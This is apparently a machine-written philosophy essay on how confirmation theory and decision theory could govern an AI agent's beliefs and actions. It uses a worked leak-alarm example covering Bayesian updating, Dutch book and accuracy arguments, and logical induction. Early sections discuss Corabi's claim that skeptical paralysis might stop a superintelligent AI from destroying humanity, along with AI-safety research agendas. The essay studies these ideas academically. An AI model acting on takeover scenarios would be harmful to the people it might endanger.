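# Confirmation Theory and Decision Theory as Principles for an AI's Beliefs and Actions

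## The question and the basic tools

Confirmation theory is the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. Decision theory, which philosophy shares with economics and statistics, studies how an agent's beliefs and goals determine what it should choose. Philosophers developed most of both theories with humans in mind, but the same questions arise for anyone designing an artificial agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach some goal. The agent needs a way to learn from what it observes and a way to turn what it has learned into action, and the accepted principles of the two theories are the obvious place to look for both.

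It is less obvious whether those principles would suffice. An agent that reasons carefully will notice that it cannot rule out some hypotheses under which nearly all its beliefs are false. People notice this too, often in a first philosophy course, and carry on as before. It isn't clear that a machine would do the same, and the philosopher Joseph Corabi has argued that it might not.

### Corabi's argument

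Corabi, who chairs the philosophy department at Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia, presents the argument in *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism* (2017) as a reason for optimism. The familiar worry is that a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any human being, would destroy humanity. Corabi grants that the worry has merit but thinks people may overstate it, because such a system might get stuck before it did anything of the kind. In steps:

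1. A superintelligent AI may run into skeptical problems that its superintelligence cannot help it to solve.
2. Human beings face skeptical problems as well, and certain idiosyncrasies of their psychology allow them to act regardless.
3. A superintelligent AI may lack those idiosyncrasies.
4. So a superintelligent AI may fall into a paralysis that human beings escape.
5. So there is some reason to hope that superintelligent AI, even if it arises, will not destroy us.

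The conclusion is modest, since the argument is qualified by "may" throughout. The claim that intelligence won't help is more plausible than it might look. On a skeptical hypothesis, the agent's evidence is exactly as it is, but most of what the agent would normally infer from it is false. Greater intelligence lets an agent draw more consequences from its evidence, but it is hard to see how that would settle a choice between two hypotheses that both fit all of that evidence. Whether the AI lacks the helpful human traits, however, depends on how people build it, so reflection on skepticism alone can't settle that question.

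The argument also assumes, without saying so, that an agent that can't solve a skeptical problem and has none of the human quirks will be paralyzed. That follows only if nothing else could lead the agent from its evidence to an act. The optimistic ending further requires that the paralysis set in before the system does serious harm, and that it last. Even then, paralysis would reassure people who fear the system but be a problem for people who want to use it, as when a controller stops acting while a pipe floods the building.

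Corabi returned to the argument in "A Collapsing Superintelligent AI?", a talk at MindFest 2025, a conference on minds and artificial intelligence. He also discussed it with Robert Lawrence Kuhn in an interview, Closer To Truth's *Joseph Corabi* (2025). According to the interview's published description, which has the same structure as the earlier paper, even an advanced AI may end in paralysis over skeptical challenges that human minds get past through their evolved psychology. The "collapse" in the talk's title seems to involve the same mechanism as this paralysis. The reference to evolution suggests that a machine might lack what humans have because natural selection shaped human minds to keep acting, and a machine need not share that history.

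Two related arguments are easy to confuse with this one. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, describes another way a superintelligent AI might be unable to act, which is that the goals it might adopt conflict with one another. This could happen even if the AI had no doubts about the facts. Corabi draws no firm conclusion and calls for further work. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) also rejects the scenario in which a superintelligent agent destroys humanity, but does so using a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent. It argues that the scenario requires an agent that can rapidly get better at predicting its environment by modifying itself, and that the model shows important limits on this. Such limits would restrict what an agent can do without giving it a reason to stop.

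### The reply from accepted principles

The natural reply to Corabi is that even if human beings rely on quirks that evolution gave them, designers can give an AI something better, namely the accepted principles of confirmation theory and decision theory. An agent that follows those principles has a procedure for getting from evidence to degrees of belief, and from degrees of belief to a choice, without needing certainty. When the skeptic points out that the agent can't be certain there is an external world, the agent can agree, assign the skeptic's hypothesis some probability, and still choose what to do. If this works, the unstated step in Corabi's argument fails, because something other than human psychology leads the agent to act.

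*Superintelligence 25*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses his list of the components that an AI's designer would have to choose. The list includes the content of the system's goals, its decision theory, and its epistemology, which covers how it forms beliefs.

The reply raises two questions, though. Which principles are accepted? And are they enough?

*From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* claims with great confidence that mainstream cognitive science has for some forty years had well-justified mathematical theories of what makes a thinking process wrong, and that students can find the science in any university textbook on thinking and decision making. This is a fair description of the core, since textbooks do teach the probability axioms and expected utility, and mostly agree on them. But the core leaves a lot open, including where an agent's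 starting probabilities should come from. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI safety), Soares and Fallenstein list realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows) under highly reliable agent designs. Including these topics in a research agenda suggests that they don't think the textbooks have solved them.

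In the blog post *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a critic of Bayesian thinking makes a useful point about whether the principles are enough. The dispute is about a regress: if every choice requires a calculation, then choosing how to calculate seems to require another, and so on. The critic's opponent answers that a mind could come with a finite repertoire of probability distributions. The critic grants that this would stop the regress if the mind also had a finite repertoire of utility functions and software fast enough to do the calculations, but objects that decision theory would then owe its success to these additions. The objection seems right, and it also applies to machines. It is perhaps less damaging there, since a designer can write the additions in, but the designer must know which ones to write.

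*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) raises another doubt about sufficiency. Its "Achilles Heel hypothesis" is that even a superintelligent system may have stable failures in how it makes decisions. If Casper is right, great capability doesn't guarantee that a system follows good principles. This problem differs from Corabi's because an agent with such a flaw may act readily but badly.

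### A leak alarm, worked through

The reply is easier to judge if we apply the principles to a case simple enough to calculate. Suppose an agent looks after a building's water supply. It can close a valve, and it has an alarm that is supposed to go off when a pipe leaks.

Before it takes a reading, the agent believes to some degree that there is a leak. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. An agent's credence before it takes a piece of evidence into account is its *prior*. In this example, the prior for a leak is 0.02. The agent also needs to know how likely the alarm is to go off with and without a leak. These probabilities are *likelihoods*, where a likelihood is the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis. Here they are 0.95 if there is a leak and 0.05 if there is none. Now the alarm goes off. The credence the agent should have after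 taking this evidence into account is its *posterior*, which it can calculate using Bayes' theorem.

Write L for "there is a leak" and A for "the alarm goes off". The probability of L given A is, by definition, the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. And the probability that both are true equals the probability of L times the probability of A given L. Putting these together gives the theorem:

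P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / P(A)

The alarm can go off in two ways, with a leak or without one, so the denominator is a sum:

P(A) = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.019 + 0.049 = 0.068

The posterior is therefore 0.019 / 0.068, or about 0.279.

Many people find this surprisingly low for an alarm that catches 95% of leaks. Out of 10,000 readings, 200 come during a leak, and the alarm goes off in 190 of them. The other 9,800 come when the pipe is intact, and the alarm goes off in 490 of those. So only 190 of the 680 alarms are genuine. False alarms outnumber true ones because leaks are rare. People very often confuse the probability of an alarm given a leak (0.95) with the probability of a leak given an alarm (0.279).

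On the Bayesian account, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the probability of that hypothesis. The alarm raised the probability of a leak from 0.02 to 0.279, so it confirmed the hypothesis that there is a leak, even though that hypothesis is still more likely false than true. Confirmation in this sense comes in degrees and is much weaker than proof.

Bayes' theorem only relates probabilities that the agent already has. A separate rule, *conditionalization*, requires the agent to adopt 0.279 as its new credence once it learns that the alarm has gone off and learns nothing more. Someone who accepts the theorem, which is mathematics, can still ask for an argument for the rule.

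Suppose a second alarm, on a separate sensor with the same error rates, also goes off. The old posterior now serves as the prior. The arithmetic is quicker with odds, the ratio of the probability that there is a leak to the probability that there isn't. The odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. After one alarm they are 19 to 49, the same credence of 0.279 as before. After two they are 361 to 49, a credence of about 0.88.

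Multiplying by 19 a second time assumes that the alarms are independent in the sense that, given a leak, the first alarm does not change the probability of the second, and the same holds given no leak. If the alarms share a wire and a fault in it sets off both, the second alarm adds less evidence. If the second alarm just copies the first, it adds none, and the credence should stay at 0.279.

To have a reason to act, the agent needs values as well as beliefs. Suppose that utility measures how good or bad an outcome is, and that closing the valve in time prevents all damage from a leak. Closing the valve then has a utility of −10 whether or not the pipe leaks, while leaving it open has a utility of −100 if the pipe leaks and 0 if it doesn't. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard principle is to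 choose the act with the highest expected utility.

After one alarm, closing the valve has an expected utility of −10, because it costs 10 whether or not there is a leak. Leaving it open has an expected utility of 0.279 × (−100) + 0.721 × 0, or about −27.9. Closing is better by about 17.9. The same calculation gives a verdict for any other evidence the agent might have:

| What the agent has observed | Credence in a leak | Leave the valve open | Close it | Better act |
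|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.02 | −2 | −10 | Leave open, by 8 |
| One reading without an alarm | 0.001 | −0.1 | −10 | Leave open, by 9.9 |
| One alarm | 0.279 | −27.9 | −10 | Close, by 17.9 |
| Two independent alarms | 0.88 | −88 | −10 | Close, by 78 |

The agent should close the valve whenever its credence in a leak exceeds 0.1, the ratio of the two costs. After one alarm, it closes the valve even though it thinks there is probably no leak. Much of the appeal of the reply to Corabi is that the agent can act sensibly on a hypothesis without being certain of it, or even thinking it likely. Leaving the valve open is also an option with its own expected utility, so the agent shouldn't treat it as the safe default when in doubt.

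### Three kinds of radical doubt

After one alarm, the agent in the example gives a credence of 0.721 to a false alarm. This is ordinary doubt, held against a background that the agent takes for granted. *Radical doubt* is doubt about a whole class of beliefs at once, and it can apply to that background in at least three places.

One is the external world. The agent has assumed that there is a building with a pipe and a sensor, but all it receives is a signal at its input, and a test rig could send the same signal with no pipe anywhere. The classic version comes from Descartes, and the forum post *A country of geniuses in a data centre* retells it in a modern setting. A man seems to be in his bedroom writing a book, and everything he sees and remembers fits. In fact, an evil demon conjured him into an empty void moments ago and makes the appropriate neurons fire. In this version the demon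 also supplies his memories, so he can't rule this out by recalling how he got there.

Some philosophers think that the modern form of the story, in which the victim lives in a computer simulation, is less threatening than it looks. David Chalmers holds that a simulated world is a real world made of bits, so someone who has always lived in one has mostly true beliefs about it. In *Illusory World Skepticism*, Susan Schneider accepts for the sake of argument that simulated worlds are metaphysically real. She denies that this answers the skeptic, since such a world can still be an illusion relative to what its inhabitant knows. The leak agent gives her view some support. If its goal is to keep water out of an actual building, it matters whether the pipe is made of copper or of bits, and the agent can't work out which it is dealing with from the claim that both are real.

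Another place is induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The agent can be sure that the building exists and still wonder why the figures 0.95 and 0.05, which presumably come from past tests, should hold today. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, pointed out that any inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that past experience can support this assumption only through another inference of the same kind. The hypothesis that the alarm's two rates swapped at midnight fits every past test as well as the ordinary hypothesis that they stayed the same. But if the rates have swapped, an alarm lowers the credence in a leak to about 0.001, and leaving the valve open becomes better by 9.9. The agent therefore needs a reason to prefer the ordinary hypothesis, and the likelihoods can't be that reason because they are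 what is in dispute.

The agent can also doubt its own reasoning. Suppose a bug makes it mix up the two conditional probabilities, so that it arrives at 0.95 instead of the correct 0.279. With the values given, the error does no harm because the agent closes the valve either way. But if closing the valve had a value of −50, the right act after one alarm would be to leave it open, with an expected value of −27.9, and the faulty agent would close it. The agent can check its calculation, but it does so with the same machinery. If it consults an outside calculator, it still has to use its own reasoning to decide whether to trust the result.

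This doubt about arithmetic is harder for the built-in principles to handle than the other two. An agent that doubts the external world, or the constancy of its alarm, can at least give the troubling hypothesis a credence and include it in the calculation. But the standard axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeys them perfectly cannot allow for the possibility that it divided 0.019 by 0.068 wrongly. This is one reason why Soares and Fallenstein list logical uncertainty as a separate item on their agenda.

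## Keeping degrees of belief consistent and revising them on evidence

The axioms that leave an agent no room to doubt its own division are few, and they look harmless. For any propositions A and B, they require that:

1. every credence lies between 0 and 1;
2. every logical truth has credence 1;
3. if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

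An agent whose credences satisfy the axioms is *coherent*. Its credences in a proposition and in that proposition's negation therefore add up to 1, as the leak agent's 0.279 and 0.721 did.

Checking whether a large set of credences is coherent, meaning that it satisfies the axioms, can take an enormous amount of computation, so a designer might prefer rough credences that are easier to compute. That choice depends partly on what an agent would lose by being incoherent.

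### The Dutch book argument

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. The agent will buy or sell a bet at what it considers the fair price, which is the payout times its credence that the bet will win. It pays 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it rains, and another 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the agent spends 120, gets back 100, and loses 20 whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two bets from the agent for 80 in total and collect 100.

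A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to exploit a violation of each axiom. It also gives the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. If an agent satisfies the axioms, no finite set of bets at its own prices can guarantee it a loss. The argument needs this converse because satisfying the axioms would be no advantage if agents that did so were just as exposed to a guaranteed loss.

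One objection is that the agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek adds that the same credences make a guaranteed *gain* possible. If someone buys both rain bets from the agent at 60 each, the agent takes in 120 and pays out 100. If the possible loss counts against incoherence, the possible gain seems to count in its favor. Hájek responds by assuming that agents accept favorable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent can then also take a sure gain when someone offers it, so incoherence no longer has a special advantage.

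A better reply, which goes back to Ramsey, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuation. A bet on rain and a bet on no rain together guarantee a payment of 100. The agent values that payment at 120 when it is split into the two bets, so its valuation depends on how someone describes the deal. Refusing to bet doesn't remove this inconsistency. The leak agent also can't refuse every gamble, since leaving the valve open is a gamble on the pipe being intact.

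The reply also assumes what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle: the fair price of several bets together is the sum of their separate fair prices. This can fail when the bets are for money. Someone with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two 2-dollar bets but refuse to take both. Stating the bets in utility avoids that example but assumes that the agent values gambles by their expected utility. So the argument supports the probability axioms for an agent that already follows a good part of standard decision theory, as the leak agent does. A designer who wanted an agent to choose in some other way would need a different argument for coherence.

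### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the laws of probability from requirements on reasoning alone, without any bets. His main assumptions were that:

- a degree of belief is a real number;
- the agent's belief in not-A depends only on its belief in A;
- its belief in "A and B" depends only on its belief in A and its belief in B given A.

Cox added some smoothness conditions and concluded that any such measure of belief can be rescaled into probability. For example, if an agent reported the square of each probability, taking square roots would recover the original numbers.

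The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument" for using standard probability theory, and the argument still has adherents. The applied paper *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) cites the theorem in describing the probability calculus as the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths.

The theorem has a gap. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructs a world with twelve possibilities and a measure of belief that meets assumptions at least as strong as Cox's, yet no rescaling turns it into a probability function. The measure differs from a probability function by a tiny amount, δ, in a few places. Suppose we take three degrees of belief, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and combine them by whatever rule the agent uses for "and". With ordinary multiplication, it doesn't matter which pair we combine first, because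 3/5 × 5/19 and 3/11 × 11/19 both equal 3/19. In Halpern's example, one order gives (3 − δ)/19 and the other gives 3/19. Cox's proof needs the two results to match, but the assumptions don't force them to, because in so small a world no chain of nested propositions has these three values together.

This worry matters for an artificial agent because, as Halpern points out, finite domains are arguably the ones of most interest in AI. The leak agent with two alarms, for example, has only eight possibilities to consider. The mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof by adding an assumption that requires infinitely many propositions. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) observes that the resulting theorem doesn't cover even the roll of a pair of dice, and replaces the assumption with an axiom that the theory must remain consistent when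 we imagine the same event repeated. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proves a similar uniqueness result directly for finite problems. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern grants that Cox at one point explicitly assumed that the order of combination makes no difference, but he considers this a strong assumption.

The mathematics therefore seems repairable, but the repair needs premises that are less obvious than Cox's originals. The premise that the strength of a belief is a single number is harder to defend. *The Credence Assumption*, a blog post by a critic of Bayesianism, rejects this premise and claims that Dutch book arguments then fail too, because they rest on Cox's theorem. De Finetti's Dutch book argument came before the theorem and doesn't use it. But the critic is partly right, because the Dutch book argument has its own version of the premise, which is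 that there is one price at which the agent will either buy or sell a bet. Suppose a bet on rain pays 100 if it rains, and an agent will buy it for at most 40 and sell it for at least 60. The agent treats a bet on no rain in the same way. A bookmaker who sells the agent both bets gets 80 and must pay 100, and one who buys both pays 120 and gets 100. Neither can exploit the agent, even though it has an imprecise credence in rain instead of a single number.

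### The accuracy argument

A third argument starts from the idea that credences should be accurate, and doesn't rely on bets or the structure of reasoning. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one, and we can measure an agent's inaccuracy by how far its credences are from these ideal values. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the distance for each proposition and adds up the results.

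The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.5, it would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case. Lower scores are more accurate, so the agent could have been sure of being more accurate without learning anything about the weather. The philosopher James Joyce first gave a version of this argument in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a theorem that, for a wide class of measures, a set of credences is incoherent exactly when some coherent set is more accurate however the world turns out.

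The result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we add up the distances without squaring them, both agents score 1 in either case and the advantage disappears. Defenders reply that unsquared distance is a bad measure, because an agent using it with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect to be most accurate by moving to 1 without new evidence. The theorem covers only measures that are *strictly proper*, on which every coherent agent expects its own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. This requirement seems reasonable, though it favors coherent credences before the argument begins.

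Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a more serious objection, about evidence. Suppose an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These credences are incoherent, and some other pairs are sure to be more accurate, such as 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails. But none of those pairs gives heads 0.7, the one value the agent has evidence for. The coherent pair that respects the evidence, 0.7 and 0.3, does worse than the original if the coin lands tails, with an inaccuracy score of 0.98 against 0.65. So the agent can't work out which credences to adopt just from knowing that some others are sure to be more accurate, though it can plausibly still conclude that something is wrong with its credence in tails.

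The argument also assumes that having a credence doesn't change the facts. A mind reader who controls whether X is true could give an agent with incoherent credences a better score than one with coherent credences. If the agent has credences of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, the mind reader makes X true, and the agent's penalty is 0.05. If the agent has any other credences, the mind reader makes X true or false so that the agent's credence in X is at least 0.5 away from the truth, and the penalty is at least 0.25. The case is contrived, but an agent whose published forecasts influence what people do is in a milder version of the same position.

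### Why conditionalize?

Everything so far concerns credences at one time. An agent could have coherent credences today and tomorrow and still revise them absurdly in between, for instance by becoming more confident that there is a leak whenever the alarm stays silent. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with noticing in 1967 that the ordinary Dutch book argument does not rule this out.

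David Lewis found a way to extend it by letting the bookmaker trade at two different times. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts, Paul Teller published Lewis's proof in 1973, long before Lewis did so himself. Let H be that a pump will fail this week, and E that tomorrow's inspection finds it vibrating. The agent's credence in E is 0.5, and its credence in H given E is also 0.5. Conditionalization would have it move to 0.5 in H on learning E, but it plans to move to 0.4. The bookmaker proceeds as follows:

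1. Today the agent pays 50 for a bet that returns 100 if H is true, with a full refund if E turns out false.
2. Today it also pays 5 for a bet that returns 10 if E is true.
3. If E turns out true, the agent sells the first bet back tomorrow for 40, its new fair price.

| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet on H | −50 | 0 (refunded) |
| Sell it back | +40 | no sale |
| Side bet on E | +5 | −5 |
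| Total | −5 | −5 |

Each deal is fair by the agent's credences when the agent accepts it. If the agent planned to move above 0.5 instead, the bookmaker would take the other side of every deal. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent following conditionalization is safe from strategies of this kind.

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument's conclusion is limited because the bookmaker needs to know today what the agent will do tomorrow. If the agent has no plan and finds itself at 0.4 after the inspection, nobody could have set up the bets in advance. The argument therefore counts only against *planning* to update in some other way, which is weaker than showing that one must conditionalize. This is a considerable weakness when the argument is applied to people, who rarely have a rule for changing their minds. It matters less for an agent whose designer has written the update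 rule into its software, because that rule is a plan that anyone who reads the code can find. An agent that acquired its habits through training may be more like people in lacking such a rule.

The same style of argument also seems to support an unreasonable requirement. Suppose the leak agent knows that a faulty software update will set its credence in a leak to 0.9 at midnight, whatever the state of the pipe. Today its credence is 0.02, and the coming fault is no reason to change that. But a bookmaker can pay the agent 2 today for a bet that returns 100 if there is a leak, then sell the same bet back tomorrow for 90. The agent is certain to lose 88. To avoid this loss, it would have to obey van Fraassen's *Reflection* principle, under which its credence in a proposition, given that its later credence will be some number, should equal that number. The agent would then have to raise its credence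 in a leak to 0.9 today because it knows a fault will raise it tomorrow. David Christensen gives the example of a drug that will convince the person who took it that they can fly.

Ray Briggs has proposed a test to separate the two cases. On this test, the loss reveals inconsistency in the agent that plans not to conditionalize, but only self-doubt in the agent that violates Reflection. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as inconsistency. Without an agreed test, it would be unwise to base the case for conditionalization on Lewis's argument alone.

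Hilary Greaves and David Wallace offer an independent argument from accuracy. Before the evidence comes in, the agent compares plans for responding to it and chooses the plan it expects to make it most accurate. Take the leak alarm again. In 10,000 readings the agent expects 190 alarms with a leak and 490 without one. If it plans to adopt credence x in a leak whenever the alarm goes off, the squared errors over those 680 readings will add up to

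190 × (1 − x)² + 490 × x²

The total error is smallest, at about 137, when x = 190/680, or 0.279, which is the value that conditionalization prescribes. It would be about 183 if the agent ignored alarms and stayed at 0.02, and about 443 if it confused the two conditional probabilities and moved to 0.95. Greaves and Wallace show that the result holds for every strictly proper measure, provided the agent will learn with certainty which one of a known list of mutually exclusive propositions is true.

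The agent uses its own prior to work out which plan is best, so the argument shows that conditionalization is best according to that prior. If leaks are ten times as common as the agent thinks, 0.279 is far too low. The argument also relies on expected utility. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow find that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes should plan to update differently. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew show, without relying on expectations, that if an agent's plan does not fit its prior in the way conditionalization requires, some other prior and plan would together be more accurate in every possible state of the world. These results support conditionalization better than the betting argument does, though they too are mainly about plans.

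### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalization assumes that the agent becomes certain of its evidence, but agents often remain uncertain of it. Suppose the leak agent can only listen for the alarm through a microphone in a noisy basement. It hears something, and its credence that the alarm went off rises from 0.068 to 0.7. Its vocabulary may contain no proposition that describes exactly what it heard.

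Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent keeps its conditional credences fixed and averages them using its new credences in the evidence:

new P(L) = P(L | A) × new P(A) + P(L | not A) × new P(not A)

Here that gives 0.279 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 0.3, or about 0.196. This is still above the threshold of 0.1, so the agent closes the valve. If the new credence in A were 1, the rule would reduce to ordinary conditionalization.

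Jeffrey's rule gives different results depending on the order of the evidence. Suppose one sound sets the agent's credence in the alarm to 0.7 and another sets it to 0.2. If the sound that sets it to 0.2 comes last, the credence in a leak ends at about 0.057 and the agent leaves the valve open. In the reverse order, the credence in a leak ends at 0.196 and the agent closes the valve. It would be odd if the right act depended on which sound came first.

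The trouble comes from describing each experience by the credence it produces, which depends on what the agent believed beforehand as well as on what it heard. Hartry Field suggested in 1978 describing the experience by its strength instead. In the original order, the first sound multiplies the odds of an alarm by about 32 and the second divides them by about 9.3. If we keep those factors fixed, the agent ends at a credence of 0.2 in the alarm whichever sound comes first. An experience that raises the agent's credence from 0.2 to 0.7 is then weaker evidence than one that raises it from 0.068 to 0.7.

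The rule also assumes that the conditional credences stay the same, and sometimes they should change. If the microphone picks up trickling water along with the ringing, the agent should become more confident in a leak even on the assumption that the alarm went off. Jeffrey did not treat the rule as a strict requirement, but that leaves open when an agent should follow it. The accuracy argument also does not fully extend to Jeffrey's rule. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew considered having the agent adopt the credences it expects to be most accurate among those that fit its new evidence. With the Brier score, this yields a different rule from Jeffrey's, and Pettigrew later showed that no strictly proper measure that adds up the scores of individual credences will yield Jeffrey's rule in this way.

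A designer can often avoid the issue by having the agent conditionalize on the microphone's recording and treat the alarm as one more hypothesis. The agent can be certain that its input contained the recording even if it isn't certain that an alarm rang. Miriam Schoenfield's work gives some support to this approach. She shows that when evidence might mislead the agent about what evidence it has, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on the fact that it received the evidence. The drawback is that the agent needs likelihoods for a great many possible recordings.

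### Zero probabilities and lost memories

To conditionalize on E, the agent sets its new credence in H to its old credence in "H and E" divided by its old credence in E. If its old credence in E was 0, this means dividing 0 by 0, so the rule gives no answer.

This can happen without any mistake. If pressure in the pipe varies continuously, each exact value may have a probability of 0 even though one of them is bound to occur. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, defends a more general updating rule for many such cases, based on Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, and proves that it is the only rule that avoids a sure loss in them. The problem is less pressing with a digital sensor, which can report only finitely many values.

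The problem is worse if the designer gave credence 0 to something that then happens. Suppose the agent's model contains no possibility in which the alarm and the drain sensor disagree, and one day they do. Conditionalization then gives the agent no new credences. Nor could conditionalizing on earlier evidence raise its credence in such an event, because a prior of 0 multiplied by any likelihood is still 0. One precaution is to give every possibility at least some credence, but the agent can only do that for possibilities its designer has thought to represent.

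Cignarale and Kuznets (2023), in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, use logic instead of probabilities to study how an agent might repair its model after an observation it had considered impossible. In one example, two agents each hold a natural number, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Agent *a* has 1 and agent *b* has 2. Unknown to *b*, *a* learned at school that the natural numbers start at 1, so *a* announces at once that it knows *b*'s number. *b* had assumed this was impossible, because an agent with 1 couldn't tell whether the other number was 0 or 2. *b* therefore looks for an assumption to change and realizes that *a* doesn't count 0 as a natural number. Cignarale and Kuznets admit that there are usually several possible repairs and offer only heuristics for choosing among them. A designer who wants an agent to recover from such surprises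 has to add something to conditionalization.

Forgetting is another problem for conditionalization. Once an agent has conditionalized on E, its credence in E is 1, and no later evidence can lower it. An agent that loses information must therefore break the rule. William Talbott gives the example of a woman who had spaghetti last night and is nearly certain of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, so in a year, when she has forgotten the meal, her credence that she ate spaghetti that night will be about 0.1. That credence seems reasonable, but she could never reach it by conditionalizing.

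Machines also have limited memory, though a designer has more control over those limits. The leak agent can delete old readings and keep only its current credence in a leak. This works until it learns something that changes what the old readings meant. If it reached 0.88 after two alarms and then learns that the second alarm copies the first, it should go back to 0.279. It can do that only if it still has the readings, or at least a record of how much weight it gave each one.

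### Logical truths the agent has not proved

Requiring credence 1 in every logical truth also causes a problem before the agent has observed anything. For example, the axioms of arithmetic settle whether some very distant digit of π is a 7, so on a strict reading of coherence the agent must have a credence of either 1 or 0 that it is. But until the agent has computed the digit, a credence of 0.1 seems far more sensible. A bookmaker who knew the digit could guarantee that the agent loses, but only by using knowledge the agent lacks. Faster hardware would not solve the general problem, since no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

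This is the logical uncertainty on Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. Soares later worked with Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues on the best-known proposal for dealing with it, *Logical Induction* (2016). It keeps the Dutch book test but weakens the bookmaker.

In this setup, the agent publishes prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences each day, and each price is its credence in that sentence. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves theorems one after another. *Traders*, which are computer programs that must compute their trades reasonably quickly, buy and sell sentences at the agent's prices. A trader exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit it.

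This requirement is much weaker than coherence. A trader may occasionally make a guaranteed profit, and the prices may violate the probability axioms on any particular day. The agent must only avoid patterns of mistakes that an efficient program could spot and keep profiting from. If no such program can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the agent's price for "this digit is a 7" should settle near 0.1 on digits it has not yet computed. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor learns to give high credence to theorems of a recognizable type well before they are proved, and that its credences become coherent in the limit.

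They prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm. It combines more and more possible traders into one large trading firm and, each day, searches for prices at which that firm cannot make a significant profit. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that an agent can have sensible credences about mathematics without knowing all of it, and it gives designers a standard for judging faster methods. Under this approach, the leak agent could have a credence below 1 that it divided 0.019 by 0.068 correctly.

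### What coherence leaves open

None of these arguments tells an agent which credences to start with. Consider three leak agents with the same alarm but different priors:

| Prior for a leak | Posterior after one alarm | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0019 | Leave open |
| 0.02 | 0.279 | Close |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Close |

All three agents can be coherent, and all three conditionalize. The arguments above can't favor one over another, because the converse theorems show that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any of them and that no other credences would make any of them more accurate in every possible state of the world. The agents disagree about how common leaks are, and coherence doesn't settle that question.

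The same is true of much stranger agents. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.99 that the alarm's chances of going off with a leak and without one were swapped at midnight, so that it now usually stays silent during a leak. When the alarm goes off, this agent becomes less confident that there is a leak, as conditionalization requires, and leaves the valve open. An agent that is almost certain that its inputs come from a test rig and that there is no building can be just as coherent. A designer who wants to avoid building either agent will need reasons other than coherence and conditionalization.

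## Deciding which observations support which hypotheses

A general rule about which observations support which hypotheses could exclude an agent that takes a ringing alarm as a sign that the pipe is intact. The rule would have to hold whatever credences an agent started with. Philosophers of science spent much of the twentieth century looking for one.

### Nicod, Hempel and the ravens

The French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed the simplest candidate rule in 1924. Under this rule, a law of the form "all F are G" gains support from anything that is both F and G, and loses support from anything that is F but not G. So a black raven supports "all ravens are black".

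In the 1940s Carl Hempel tried to make this as exact as deductive logic. Roughly, on his account, an observation confirms a hypothesis if it entails everything the hypothesis implies about the particular objects observed. He also held that confirmation must meet certain conditions, including these three:

- *Equivalence:* evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any logically equivalent hypothesis.
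- *Special consequence:* evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from it.
- *Consistency:* evidence never confirms two hypotheses that cannot both be true.

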